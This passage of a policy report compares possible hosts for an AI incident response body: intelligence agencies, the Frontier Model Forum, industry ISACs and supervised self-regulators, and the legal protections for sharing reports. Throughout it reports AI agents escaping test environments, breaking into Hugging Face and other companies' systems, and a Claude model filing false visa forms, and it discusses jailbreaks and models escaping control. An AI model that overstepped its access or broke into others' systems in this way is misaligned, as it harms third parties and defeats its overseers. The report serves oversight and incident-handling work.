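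Only the software flaw clearly falls under the American equities process. The charter covers vulnerabilities in information systems and technologies but excludes the misuse of normal features, and a lawyer could argue that typing a cunning request into a chatbot is such misuse. The model's skill at attacking is not a vulnerability. An intelligence agency that received the report could therefore keep the other two findings secret without a board, a time limit or a yearly review.

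An agency might want the jailbreak so it can make a commercial model do work that the developer's terms forbid, or so it can try it on a foreign company's model. The public interest usually favors fixing the flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak within days without users installing anything, so there is little risk of people ignoring a patch, as they did before WannaCry. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to fix because no fix reaches the copies already in circulation. For those models, an incident response body might reasonably warn people in general terms and withhold the jailbreak's exact wording.

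### The American reporting channel

The NSA opened an AI Security Center in September 2023, inside the centre where it already worked with companies and foreign partners on defence, according to the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The Super Intelligence Security Center, named in October's voluntary practices, appears to be the same centre, renamed to match the government's new vocabulary. CISA, the civilian agency that defends networks, also helped to write the practices, but The Vanguard USA names it only as the recipient of cybersecurity reports that the law requires, while the voluntary details go to the NSA and CAISSI.

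The NSA is also a customer of AI developers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). A June executive order lets developers give federal officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A separate directive tells defence and intelligence agencies to get such models to their staff quickly. A report that a model had broken into several networks would alarm the NSA's defenders, but it would also interest the staff who buy tools for its operators.

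Agencies' access to AI models has been uneven. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got full use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 10 June, without clear guidance from the White House. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). If models now find most flaws, decisions about who can use them help determine whether a defender or a spy sees a flaw first.

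The SI Force is above both agencies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, also directs the intelligence office that has a seat on the equities board and prepares the yearly figures. According to Stan, the reporting system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is building is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Developers would therefore report jailbreaks to a system designed by the Pentagon. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early or mid-February 2027, depending on whether the count starts with Trump's announcement or with the charter.

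Michael has also vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The effect on reporting depends on what triggers these measures. The illustrative firm from the discussion of incentives stood to lose $20 million if its report reached an enforcer and $40 million if its silence came to light, which had a 10 per cent chance of happening. In this extended example, an export ban would cost the firm a further $180 million, and every report is assumed to reach the officials who can impose the ban.

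- If only silence triggers the ban, reporting costs 20 + 0.5 − 1 = $19.5 million and silence costs 0.1 × 220 = $22 million. The firm reports, narrowly.
- If a frank report could also trigger the ban, because it reveals a dangerous model, reporting costs $199.5 million. The firm stays silent.

The threat therefore works only if developers believe that a candid report will never be the reason for a ban. They have no public assurance of this, and the government had already blocked Anthropic's models once, in June.

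Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, has tied it more closely to enforcement. He said it would coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He also said the government wants to verify companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That is reasonable, but the British and Australian agencies made their reporting channels more attractive by promising to keep reports away from regulators, while the American task force has regulators among its leaders. November's advice on limiting liability does little to change this for developers.

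Outside auditors may soon know about incidents as well. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. If the auditors start work before the task force reports, they may find incidents before anyone has decided where to report them.

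### The case for a national security host

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, made the fullest argument for treating AI incidents as a national security matter in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He starts from the worst cases in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, each of which could kill thousands of people in a short time. He argues that AI could soon do the same, through a biological weapon, an attack on the electricity grid or a model that escapes human control, and should have rules like those for these fields.

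Under his plan, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public: a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur exploit software flaws, and an amateur then used it to do so, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. The plan would therefore cover near misses that the American state laws leave out.

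The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, demand extensive access to the model and documents, and then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Existing safety institutes have none of these powers.

The plan covers models after public release, so it would not have covered the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. To close this gap, the law would have to require a security case for internal use too, which Ortega accepts a developer could in principle write. The definition also gives developers an incentive to write vague cases, which make fewer claims that an event could weaken. The agency would therefore need a say in the wording.

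Ortega's plan supports a host with legal powers more than one inside an intelligence agency. He refers only to "a government agency", and his models are civilian: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the aviation authorities and the bodies that oversee dangerous biological research. His agency would both investigate and order changes, whereas American aviation gives those jobs to separate bodies.

The stronger argument for an intelligence host is that it would have the skills, the secure buildings and any secret evidence of a foreign state's involvement from the first day. But a civilian body can ask for that evidence without being part of an intelligence agency. A few cleared staff could send the NSA the technical traces of an attack and ask whether it recognises them, while withholding the developer's name and any jailbreak. This would be slower than the NCSC's arrangement, and an experienced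 analyst might well guess the developer from the traces. But the NSA would learn of a new software flaw only when the civilian body had to reveal it to ask its question, and by then the civilian body could already have told the vendor.

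## Industry bodies funded by their members

Companies can also exchange reports among themselves, so that no agency can classify a finding or keep a flaw for its own use. American banks have done this since 1999 and airlines since 2014, through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which a 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up. Six large American companies have a similar body for AI, the Frontier Model Forum. It is the closest the AI industry has come to building an incident response body, but it played no visible part when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

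### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in testimony to a House subcommittee. xAI, whose models the US government tests, is not among them.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires it to acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks, have a review process that could delay or stop a release, support outside research, and promise at least three years of funding. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

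Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The six directors named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are all employees of member companies, and at least four of them work in policy or public affairs. At its launch, the Forum promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (*Our purpose*). Neither the annual report nor the Forum's description of its governance mentions such a board.

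The Forum's first tax return, republished by Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum collected $2 million in dues and spent just over $1 million, a fifth of it on lawyers. It reported one employee. It had a conflict-of-interest policy covering directors' finances and family ties, but no whistleblower policy. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year.

The Forum doesn't publish its fees, but $2 million from four members and $3 million from six both work out to $500,000 per member. The tax return also lists $500,000 that the Forum was still owed in June 2024, which could be one late payment. If the fees are equal, losing one member would cost the Forum a sixth of its income. A body that got 45 per cent of its dues from one developer would depend much more on that developer.

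The Forum also manages the larger, $12 million AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropic donors set up to pay for outside research. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an industry association now awards grants to researchers who might one day have to investigate its members.

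### What the members agreed to share

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that lets them exchange information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, narrowly scoped and restricted to member firms. The Forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections, since competitors that exchange information run antitrust risks.

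The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the Forum's members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It doesn't give the number of items or contributing firms, or an example of a safeguard that changed as a result. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

A report of an escaped agent doesn't fit the agreement neatly. A developer could describe the escape as a capability of concern, because it reveals autonomy and hacking skill, but none of the three categories covers what happened, who was harmed or which control failed. The Forum treats information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate matters. Its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 describe incident reporting as one-way, usually from industry to an authority and within a set time, and incident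 response as work for internal teams and affected parties. A companion brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026), describes briefings to government as another form of voluntary sharing, shaped by what both sides agree is useful.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its terms, so it is unclear whether a member can keep its name off a report, how soon it should warn the others, or what happens if it withholds information. Any penalty would presumably come from a board on which the offending company has a seat.

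### The Forum and the July attack

No public record shows whether OpenAI used the Frontier Model Forum to warn the other members before telling the public that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing about the attack. The Forum published security practices for AI agents in June, and its first paper after the attack, on 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools.

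The members did react to one another, but in public. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic began the search that found its own three break-ins after learning of OpenAI's case. A sharing agreement should prompt this kind of search, but OpenAI's public announcement would have been enough to prompt it. According to GovAI, the public learned of the year's incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, breached companies and government testers. The Forum may have been useful in private, but outsiders have no way to know.

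When Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code, according to The Record. The team had to switch to an open-weight model running on its own machines. The Forum's members could have solved this problem. Someone able to contact each developer directly might have got the filters relaxed for a known victim within hours. But Hugging Face was not a member of the Forum, and the agreement gave it no right to ask.

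### How banks and airlines do it

The Financial Services ISAC, or FS-ISAC, charges members according to their size. In the mid-2010s its advertised fees ranged from about $250 a year for the smallest institutions to just under $50,000 for the largest banks, and firms that paid nothing could still receive the most urgent alerts. Members can submit reports under their own name or anonymously. Staff remove identifying details from anonymous reports before passing them on. A colour label on each report shows who may receive it, from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone.

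Members fund the centre, but it has never been entirely separate from government. In 2003 the Treasury paid $2 million to upgrade it to serve small banks as well as large ones, and the centre later placed staff at the Department of Homeland Security's cyber watch centre. The Aviation ISAC, founded in 2014 with Boeing's backing, works similarly for airlines, airports and manufacturers.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Financial Services ISAC | Aviation ISAC |
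| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may join | Frontier developers and large deployers | Financial firms of any size | Airlines, airports, manufacturers and suppliers |
| Fees | Apparently $500,000 each | By size of firm | By size of firm |
| Duty to share | None | None | None |
| Anonymous reports | Not public | Yes | Yes, through staff |
| Links with government | Voluntary briefings | Treasury and Homeland Security | Aviation and security agencies |

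Anonymity works for banks because thousands of them face the same criminals, but six frontier developers would often recognise one another's reports.

A more basic difference is that a bank reporting a hack describes what somebody else did to it, while a developer reporting an escaped agent describes what its own product did, often to a company outside the group. Every bank in the group is a potential victim of the same attackers, so a bank that warns its rivals expects useful warnings back. Aviation handles these two kinds of report separately. Airlines send warnings about hackers to the Aviation ISAC, while pilots send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, under FAA rules that shield them from some penalties. An ISAC for AI would suit reports of stolen model weights or new jailbreaks. It would suit control incidents less well, and the pilots' system is a closer model for those.

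### How much members share

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) that firms as a group gain from sharing security information, but each has a reason to use what the others share and contribute nothing. Without some further incentive, the group shares too little.

The finance and aviation centres don't routinely publish how many of their members contribute. The best-known count comes from a government exchange, the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which passes technical signs of attacks between agencies and companies. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 non-federal organisations were receiving its data and six were sending any. Some participants were ISACs that each passed on information from many firms, so the number of sources was higher. Contributions can also depend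 heavily on a few participants. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of shared indicators had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

A group of six should find it easier to keep members sharing reports. Suppose each member has one incident a year, reporting it costs the member $0.5 million in legal work and risk, and the report saves each of the other five $0.3 million. Each member then receives five reports worth $1.5 million in total, so it should keep sharing if it would lose those reports by staying silent. This only works if the others can tell when a member is withholding a report, which is difficult because a developer that hides an incident looks exactly like one that didn't have any.

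The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, deals with free riders by requiring each member to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence and scoring what it sends. Security companies can meet a quota because they see attacks on their customers every day. It would make no sense to require AI developers to report a minimum number of escaped agents. The nearest substitute would be an outside check of each developer's test logs, but the Forum's members haven't publicly agreed to one.

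### What this kind of host does well and badly

The best argument for an industry host is speed. Engineers at rival firms share a technical vocabulary, and a warning doesn't have to pass through a ministry. In 2012 and 2013, when attackers flooded one American bank's website after another with junk traffic, the first banks hit shared details of the traffic through FS-ISAC so that later targets could prepare. The Forum's members already have the legal agreement and secure channel for this, which a new body might need a year to set up.

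The Forum also has no public funding for a government to cut, unlike the Multi-State ISAC, which lost most of its members after the US government stopped paying for it in 2025. However, keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about $2.2 million a year at the SEI's average cost per employee, nearly three-quarters of the Forum's 2025 revenue.

The main weakness is that the Forum has no duty to anyone except its members. It has a public-spirited mission and may well help companies fix jailbreaks faster. But if a member's agent breaks into a hospital, the information that would help the hospital would also embarrass the member, and the agreement restricts it to the member's competitors. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen said the July attack should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". The attack suggests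 that outsiders can't rely on the agreement to learn what happened. It isn't strong evidence that the agreement failed, because the agreement was never meant to stop one firm's test from going wrong.

Members may also use the body to work on their own commercial problems. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals that copy their models by training on the outputs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for technology buyers. The copying is certainly a business problem, and it could also be a safety problem if the copies lack safeguards. A small staff that works for six companies will probably deal with problems that cost those companies money before a problem that mainly harms outsiders.

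The Forum also leaves out many developers and users. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They find this more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. If somebody releases such a worm, no developer will have logs of it, and the first reports will come from the owners of infected computers. Matias and Zhang add that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. Few of the people running these tools could ever qualify for the Forum.

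Smaller developers also worry about competition. When OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a separate standards body, the head of Cohere, a smaller rival, called the big laboratories a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An incident body run by the largest firms would raise the same suspicion whenever it published something damaging about a smaller firm.

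### Wider exchanges and an outside host

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, published a draft of a broader industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, tell affected organisations promptly, cover both open and proprietary systems, and prevent any single vendor from controlling its findings. These terms answer several objections to the Forum, but they are principles in a draft that the group opened to outside contributions. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published". However, members could withhold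 reports of near misses more easily than other reports.

The AI-ISAC that the White House proposed in its AI Action Plan would serve a different group, the operators of critical infrastructure. Power companies and hospitals would mostly receive information, while a handful of AI developers would have most of what is worth sending, so the centre would lack the mutual need that keeps banks in their exchange.

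Such a centre would also be hard to fund. If it cost $20 million a year and six developers each paid the Forum's apparent fee of $500,000, they would cover $3 million. Raising the other $17 million from users would take 3,400 members paying an average of $5,000 each. An established centre could do that, but a new one would need a subsidy for years.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from companies, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers, but the conflicts of interest they disclosed mainly concern other recommendations, such as auditing standards. The ranking shows support for a trusted system, but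 not whom the respondents would trust to run it.

Some researchers would prefer that neither an industry association nor a government agency handle incident reporting. Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. A non-profit or university could provide this if neither developers nor any single government controlled its budget. It could take reports from victims, users and employees, whom the Forum's agreement leaves out, and it would have no members to protect. But it would lack the Forum's main advantage, because developers would not be used to confiding in it and would not risk losing warnings from each other by staying silent.

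Like CERT/CC, an outside body would have the most leverage when an agent has reached somebody else's systems, because the victim can report it. The body could start with these incidents, which made up about half of those in TechRadar's count of developers' disclosures. For escapes that stayed inside a laboratory, it could seek an arrangement with the Forum in which members send it a copy of whatever they tell one another. The Forum has said it wants its sharing to work alongside new incident reporting channels.

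## Legal protection for competitors that share incident information

American companies that privately trade information with competitors risk an antitrust case, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was slow to negotiate. Any AI incident response body that passes one developer's report to another will face the same problem. In 2015 Congress removed much of the risk of sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks, but the law it passed applies much more clearly to an AI agent that breaks into a server than to one that misbehaves without breaking into anything.

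### The risks of telling a competitor

Federal antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can treat an exchange of sensitive information between competitors as evidence of such an agreement, and a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can collect three times its losses. An account of how an agent escaped from a test reveals nothing about prices, but it would reveal part of the developer's release schedule if the developer added that it was postponing its next model for three months to fix the problem. If rivals then postponed their own models too, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had agreed to hold products back.

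Sharing incident information can also make it harder for a company to keep that information confidential. A company can normally refuse to reveal what it told its lawyers, but it usually loses this privilege if it shows the same material to outsiders. Courts protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that describes its monitoring system to five rivals without a confidentiality agreement could lose the right to stop them copying it. Journalists can request a federal agency's copy of an incident report under the Freedom of Information Act, a regulator can use the report to open a case, and a plaintiff's lawyers can demand it from anyone who has it.

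In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC reaffirmed the Justice Department's view from 2000 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The statement covers only cyber threats and doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so a developer that wants to share other kinds of safety information has less official advice.

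### What the 2015 Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, with each other and with the government, even where another law would forbid it. Its usual abbreviation, CISA 2015, invites confusion with the agency CISA. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

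- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one
- a way of defeating a security control
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker
- hostile probing of a system, or unauthorised remote access to it
- the harm that an incident caused or could cause, including what data the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

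A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that blocks hostile traffic. The definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into somebody else's system without consent. The Act covers sharing only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or the information on it.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, by hand or with software, personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. With a phishing email, DHS and DOJ would normally let the company share the sender's address but not the recipients' names. They also warn that whole hard drives and bulk network logs may fall outside the Act, because these contain much besides indicators. That is a serious limit for an AI incident body, since the best evidence of why an agent misbehaved is often its complete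 log.

Sharing that meets these conditions has several legal protections. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other investigate a threat. But the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges about "future competitive planning", so the exemption probably wouldn't protect the developer that announced its postponed model to rivals. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company over the sharing itself. If an agent broke into another company's server, that company could still sue the developer over the break-in.

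Under the U.S. Code, sharing indicators with the federal government does not waive privilege or trade secrecy, and agencies must withhold them from public-records requests. Governments may not use them to regulate a company's "lawful" activities, but this protection is weak for a developer because a regulator could argue that breaking into another company's network was not lawful. Federal agencies may also use shared indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including violations of the main U.S. anti-hacking law. A developer probably does not commit this crime when its agent hacks somebody uninstructed, since the offence generally requires intent, but a cautious lawyer would worry about it. Congress wrote the Act mainly for victims of hackers, who benefit when prosecutors see their reports.

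### An agent that breaks in and an agent that files false forms

Suppose that during a test an agent finds an unknown flaw in another company's server and uses it to get in. The flaw is a security vulnerability, the agent's method is a way of exploiting it, and a list of the files it copied describes the harm. The Act defines a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. This definition doesn't require a human attacker or a hostile motive, so it can cover an agent that nobody told to attack. If the developer warns its competitors so that they can protect the same software, it has a cybersecurity purpose, and its account of the flaw and the method probably qualifies.

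An explanation of why the agent attacked is less certain to qualify for the Act's protection. An incident body would want to know what behaviour the developer had rewarded in training, what instructions the agent had and why nobody was monitoring it. A lawyer could argue that these facts are attributes of the threat, and DHS and DOJ accept that background information, such as how a system ran before a break-in, can qualify if it is necessary to describe the threat. But competitors can patch a server without knowing how the developer trained its model, so the training details may not be necessary. The Act protects the kind of information that CERT/CC already handles more clearly than it protects information specific to AI incidents.

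An agent might also file false forms on a public website, as a Claude model did with visa applications. This exploits no flaw and defeats no security control, because anyone can submit the form. The best argument for covering it is that false entries damage the integrity of the website's records. But the Act covers only unauthorised efforts, and DHS and DOJ read its definition as excluding authorised activity that incidentally causes trouble, such as heavy use of bandwidth. Terms of service banning automated submissions might not bring the filings under the Act either, since it excludes actions that solely violate a consumer agreement. A report about the forms is therefore probably not protected.

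Slightly different facts could change that answer. An agent that got past a check meant to block automated users would have defeated a security control, and one that crashed the site by sending too many forms would have harmed its availability. An escape from a sealed test environment is also a closer case, even if the agent touches nobody else's system, because the barriers are arguably security controls. It would be harder to argue for protection if an agent merely ignored an instruction in its prompt.

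Sharing outside the Act is still legal, but these protections do not apply. For the forms, the antitrust risk would be small, because a rival would learn almost nothing of commercial value from them. The sender would still have to worry about privilege and lawsuits. If a federal agency held the report, the sender would also need to know whether the ordinary exemptions from public-records requests applied. An incident body might therefore receive full accounts of software flaws but sparse accounts of strange behaviour, and conclude that flaws were the main problem.

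### How the recipient changes the protection

The table shows how far the Act protects a company that shares an indicator with each of four kinds of recipient. It leaves out the antitrust exemption, which covers what private companies tell one another no matter which body they also report to.

| Protection | Homeland Security's channel | Another federal agency, such as CAISSI or the NSA | A private body or a rival | A foreign government's institute |
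| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to share despite other laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dismissal of lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Only in two exceptions | Yes | No |
| Privilege and trade secrecy preserved | Yes | Yes | Not by the Act; a contract may help | Not by the Act |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Not needed for a purely private body | Depends on that country's law |
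| No use in regulating lawful activity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A developer that follows October's voluntary practices and sends an indicator directly to CAISSI or the NSA generally gets no protection from lawsuits. DHS and DOJ explain that this holds even if the agency immediately forwards the indicator to DHS. The protection does cover a regulated company's communications with its own regulator, and follow-up discussion of an indicator that the company has already shared in a protected way. A developer would therefore be safer submitting the indicator through DHS's web form before calling CAISSI.

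A developer that uses the web form to gain protection from private lawsuits also sends its report to prosecutors, because Homeland Security must automatically pass indicators to the other departments listed in the U.S. Code, including Commerce, Defense and Justice. It can slow this down only through controls that all the departments' heads have agreed to. The president can designate a second channel after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the Act rules out the Defense Department, including the NSA. Commerce could therefore become a protected channel, run by CAISI, without a new law.

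A private host, such as an ISAC or a private university, avoids this automatic distribution. It can also require members to contribute reports in return for warnings, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, whereas the Act gives federal agencies no power to require this. But regulators and plaintiffs can still demand a private host's files. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure keeps mandatory reports out of civil cases, but the Act doesn't do the same for indicators. The Act also leaves contracts in force, so an outside laboratory that promised a developer secrecy could breach its contract by warning others about that developer's agent.

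The Act excludes foreign powers, a term that covers foreign governments and organisations they openly control. It would therefore give no protection to a developer reporting to UK AISI, and probably none to one reporting to a state-owned German institute. The developer would have to rely on its access agreement and on local law. A foreign company or an independent non-profit could still qualify as a private body.

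### Private meetings with officials

Companies sometimes need to meet officials as a group to discuss an incident, and a separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, governs such meetings. It generally requires a group that advises a federal agency to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records, with limited grounds for closing meetings. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a special exemption from the Act to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies in one industry meet officials privately and give them joint advice. The department ended the council in March 2025.

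Companies can still telephone an agency, and officials can still gather facts from several of them at once, but joint recommendations are harder. If six developers met Homeland Security after an attack by an AI agent and advised it on new safeguards, the meeting might have to be public unless the department had a similar exemption in place. The 2015 Act doesn't clearly solve this, because its rule for federal agencies mentions public-records requests but not advisory meetings. A private host can hold closed meetings of its members, as long as no agency is using the group as its adviser.

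### Two lapses and a deadline in December

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. A stopgap spending law revived the Act about six weeks later, in November. It lapsed briefly again in early 2026 before Congress extended it to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Another stopgap, which the House passed on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, extended it to 11 December, as MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports.

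In early December 2026 the Act was still in force. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes talks on another stopgap funding bill, lasting until late March, which could extend the Act as earlier ones did. If the Act lapses, companies will still be protected for information they have already shared, but not for anything they share afterward.

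A longer renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act for ten years, one of which would also have protected sharing during the 2025 lapse. Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Peters is retiring.

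It is unclear how much the lapses reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. This is his impression rather than a count, and his members must share information to belong. The lapses also overlapped with staff cuts at CISA, which Daniel blames for the agency issuing fewer alerts, so any fall in sharing might have had little to do with the law. Legal protection alone was not enough to get most organisations to share, since few of those in Homeland Security's automated programme sent it anything even when the Act was fully in force.

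New programmes may depend on the Act more than established ones. In July, according to Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle, the federal flaw-sharing programme, relies on the Act's protections. The associations were lobbying for the Act's renewal, but a lack of legal cover could plausibly deter companies from joining a new exchange more than it would push them to leave an old one.

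The House has included a renewal of the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Section 1706 would also define AI in the law, update the sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. In July, the Senate voted against starting debate on its own version. Daniel would prefer a shorter renewal that gives Congress time to rewrite the law's definitions. He thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wants them to include distillation attacks, which copy a model by training another on its outputs.

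Both proposals mainly concern AI as a tool or target of attackers. To protect a report about the false visa forms, Congress would probably have to widen the definition of an indicator to include harmful actions an AI system takes without instruction, even if they involve no break-in. A wider definition would also let developers exchange more under the antitrust exemption, so the ban on sharing competitive plans would matter more, particularly if developers wanted to discuss delaying a model.

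## Self-regulators supervised by a government agency

Besides exempting a private body's members from antitrust law, Congress can let the body write binding rules, charge every firm in an industry and fine those that break the rules, as long as a government agency can overrule it. American power companies and stockbrokers already answer to bodies like this. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on would be modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator, according to The Straits Times. An AI incident response body hosted by such a body would have a secure income and could oblige developers to cooperate, but it would work alongside people whose job is to punish the firms that report to it.

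### How the power passes to a private body

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does similar work for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both get their power in the same steps:

1. Congress passes a law that allows a private organisation to regulate an industry, and sets conditions.
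2. An agency certifies an organisation that meets the conditions. FERC had to satisfy itself that NERC had the technical ability for the job and would be independent of the power companies.
3. The organisation drafts rules, which generally bind nobody until the agency approves them. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it can't write the standard itself. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules.
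4. The firms have to pay. FERC approves NERC's whole budget every year, while the SEC reviews FINRA's fees but not its budget.
5. The organisation inspects firms and penalises those that break the rules.
6. A penalised firm can appeal to the agency, and then to a federal court.

The agency's veto is supposed to stop the industry from writing rules to suit itself, but it also gives the government a way to influence the private body. Since February 2025 an executive order has required independent agencies, including FERC and the SEC, to submit significant rules to the White House for review. A president who disliked an AI self-regulator's rules could therefore try to influence them through the agency that supervises it.

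### NERC before and after the 2003 blackout

Power companies founded NERC in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. For nearly four decades its standards were voluntary, and it relied on peer pressure to enforce them. On 14 August 2003 overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees. The local company's alarm system had failed without its operators noticing, and the outage spread until about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards, and their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

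Congress did so in August 2005. FERC certified NERC in July 2006 and in March 2007 approved 83 standards, which became enforceable that June. The change took almost four years even though the industry had been writing standards for decades and a blackout had just shown why they mattered.

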